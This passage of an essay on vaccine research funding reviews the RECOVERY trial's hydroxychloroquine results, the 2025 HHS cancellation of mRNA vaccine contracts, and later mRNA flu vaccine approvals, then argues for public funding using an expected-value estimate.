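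The RECOVERY trial randomly assigned 1,561 patients to hydroxychloroquine and 3,155 to usual care. Within 28 days, 27.0% of the hydroxychloroquine group and 25.0% of the usual-care group had died. The difference may have been due to chance, but the trial ruled out a substantial benefit. The FDA withdrew its authorisation of the drug in June.

Nobody knew in March 2020 that messenger RNA would work and hydroxychloroquine wouldn't. The important difference is that doctors gave hydroxychloroquine to patients outside trials before anyone had the results. Those doctors exposed their patients to the same risk as patients in a trial but learned very little, because they had no comparable group of untreated patients. The RECOVERY trial also tested several other treatments, and found that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, cut deaths among patients on ventilators by about a third.

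### The cancellations of 2025

In May 2025 the US Department of Health and Human Services revoked a contract of nearly $600 million with Moderna for a bird flu vaccine, according to The Cancer Letter's *HHS halts nearly $500M in mRNA-related vaccine contracts*. On 5 August the department announced that it was winding down another 22 messenger-RNA projects, supported by BARDA and worth nearly $500 million. It had also turned down proposals from Pfizer and Sanofi, according to Bloomberg Law's *HHS Cancels mRNA Vaccine Projects Worth About $500 Million* (2025). Some contracts in their final stages could finish, but ABC News' *RFK Jr. cancels at least $500M in mRNA vaccine funding* (2025) reported that there would be no new projects. The decision did not affect messenger-RNA research elsewhere in the department, according to The Washington Post's *RFK Jr. announces end to some mRNA contracts*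 (2025).

Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, said that mRNA vaccines didn't protect effectively against infections such as Covid-19 and flu, and promised to move their funding to "safer, broader vaccine platforms". In AJMC's *RFK Jr Axes $500 Million in Funding for mRNA Vaccine Development* (2025), Paul Offit, a vaccine specialist, called the decision "just wrong" and said it could leave the country vulnerable in a future pandemic.

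Later events count against Kennedy's claim about flu. The FDA declined to review Moderna's flu vaccine in February 2026, but approved it on 5 August, exactly a year after the cancellations. Park's *FDA Approves the First mRNA Flu Vaccine* (2026) reported that it was up to 27% more effective than existing vaccines in a trial of more than 40,000 people over 50. The European Union had already authorised Moderna's combined flu and Covid-19 vaccine in April, and a clinic in Germany gave the first dose on 27 November, according to Gândul's *Premieră medicală în Germania* (2026). Canada approved both vaccines that month, according to Head Topics' *Health Canada Approves Moderna mRNA Flu and Combo Vaccines* (2026).

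Marty Makary, the head of the FDA, gave a better argument for the cuts. In BioSpace's *FDA’s Makary Backs mRNA Vaccines* (2026), he said he believed in the technology, but companies had made more than $50 billion from it and "can fund their own research". Public money adds little if companies would do the work anyway. ARIA used the same reasoning when it cancelled part of its AI programme.

That is plausible for seasonal flu, because its vaccines have buyers every year. It is much less plausible for a virus that may never spread among people, because a company may have no buyers until a pandemic begins. Even then, the company receives only a small part of the benefit. Ahuja and colleagues cite an estimate that raising the world's vaccine capacity from two billion to three billion courses a year was worth $1.75 trillion, of which the manufacturers would have received about $30 billion in revenue.

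Suppose there is a 2% chance each year of another pandemic as costly as Covid-19, and that the cancelled projects had a 5% chance of bringing a vaccine forward by one month. If getting a vaccine a month sooner is worth $500 billion, their expected benefit would be $500 million a year, roughly what all 22 projects cost in total. Kennedy's wish for other platforms is reasonable, since messenger RNA may work badly against the next virus, but the case for a varied portfolio supports adding those platforms while keeping messenger RNA, which produced a vaccine fastest in 2020.
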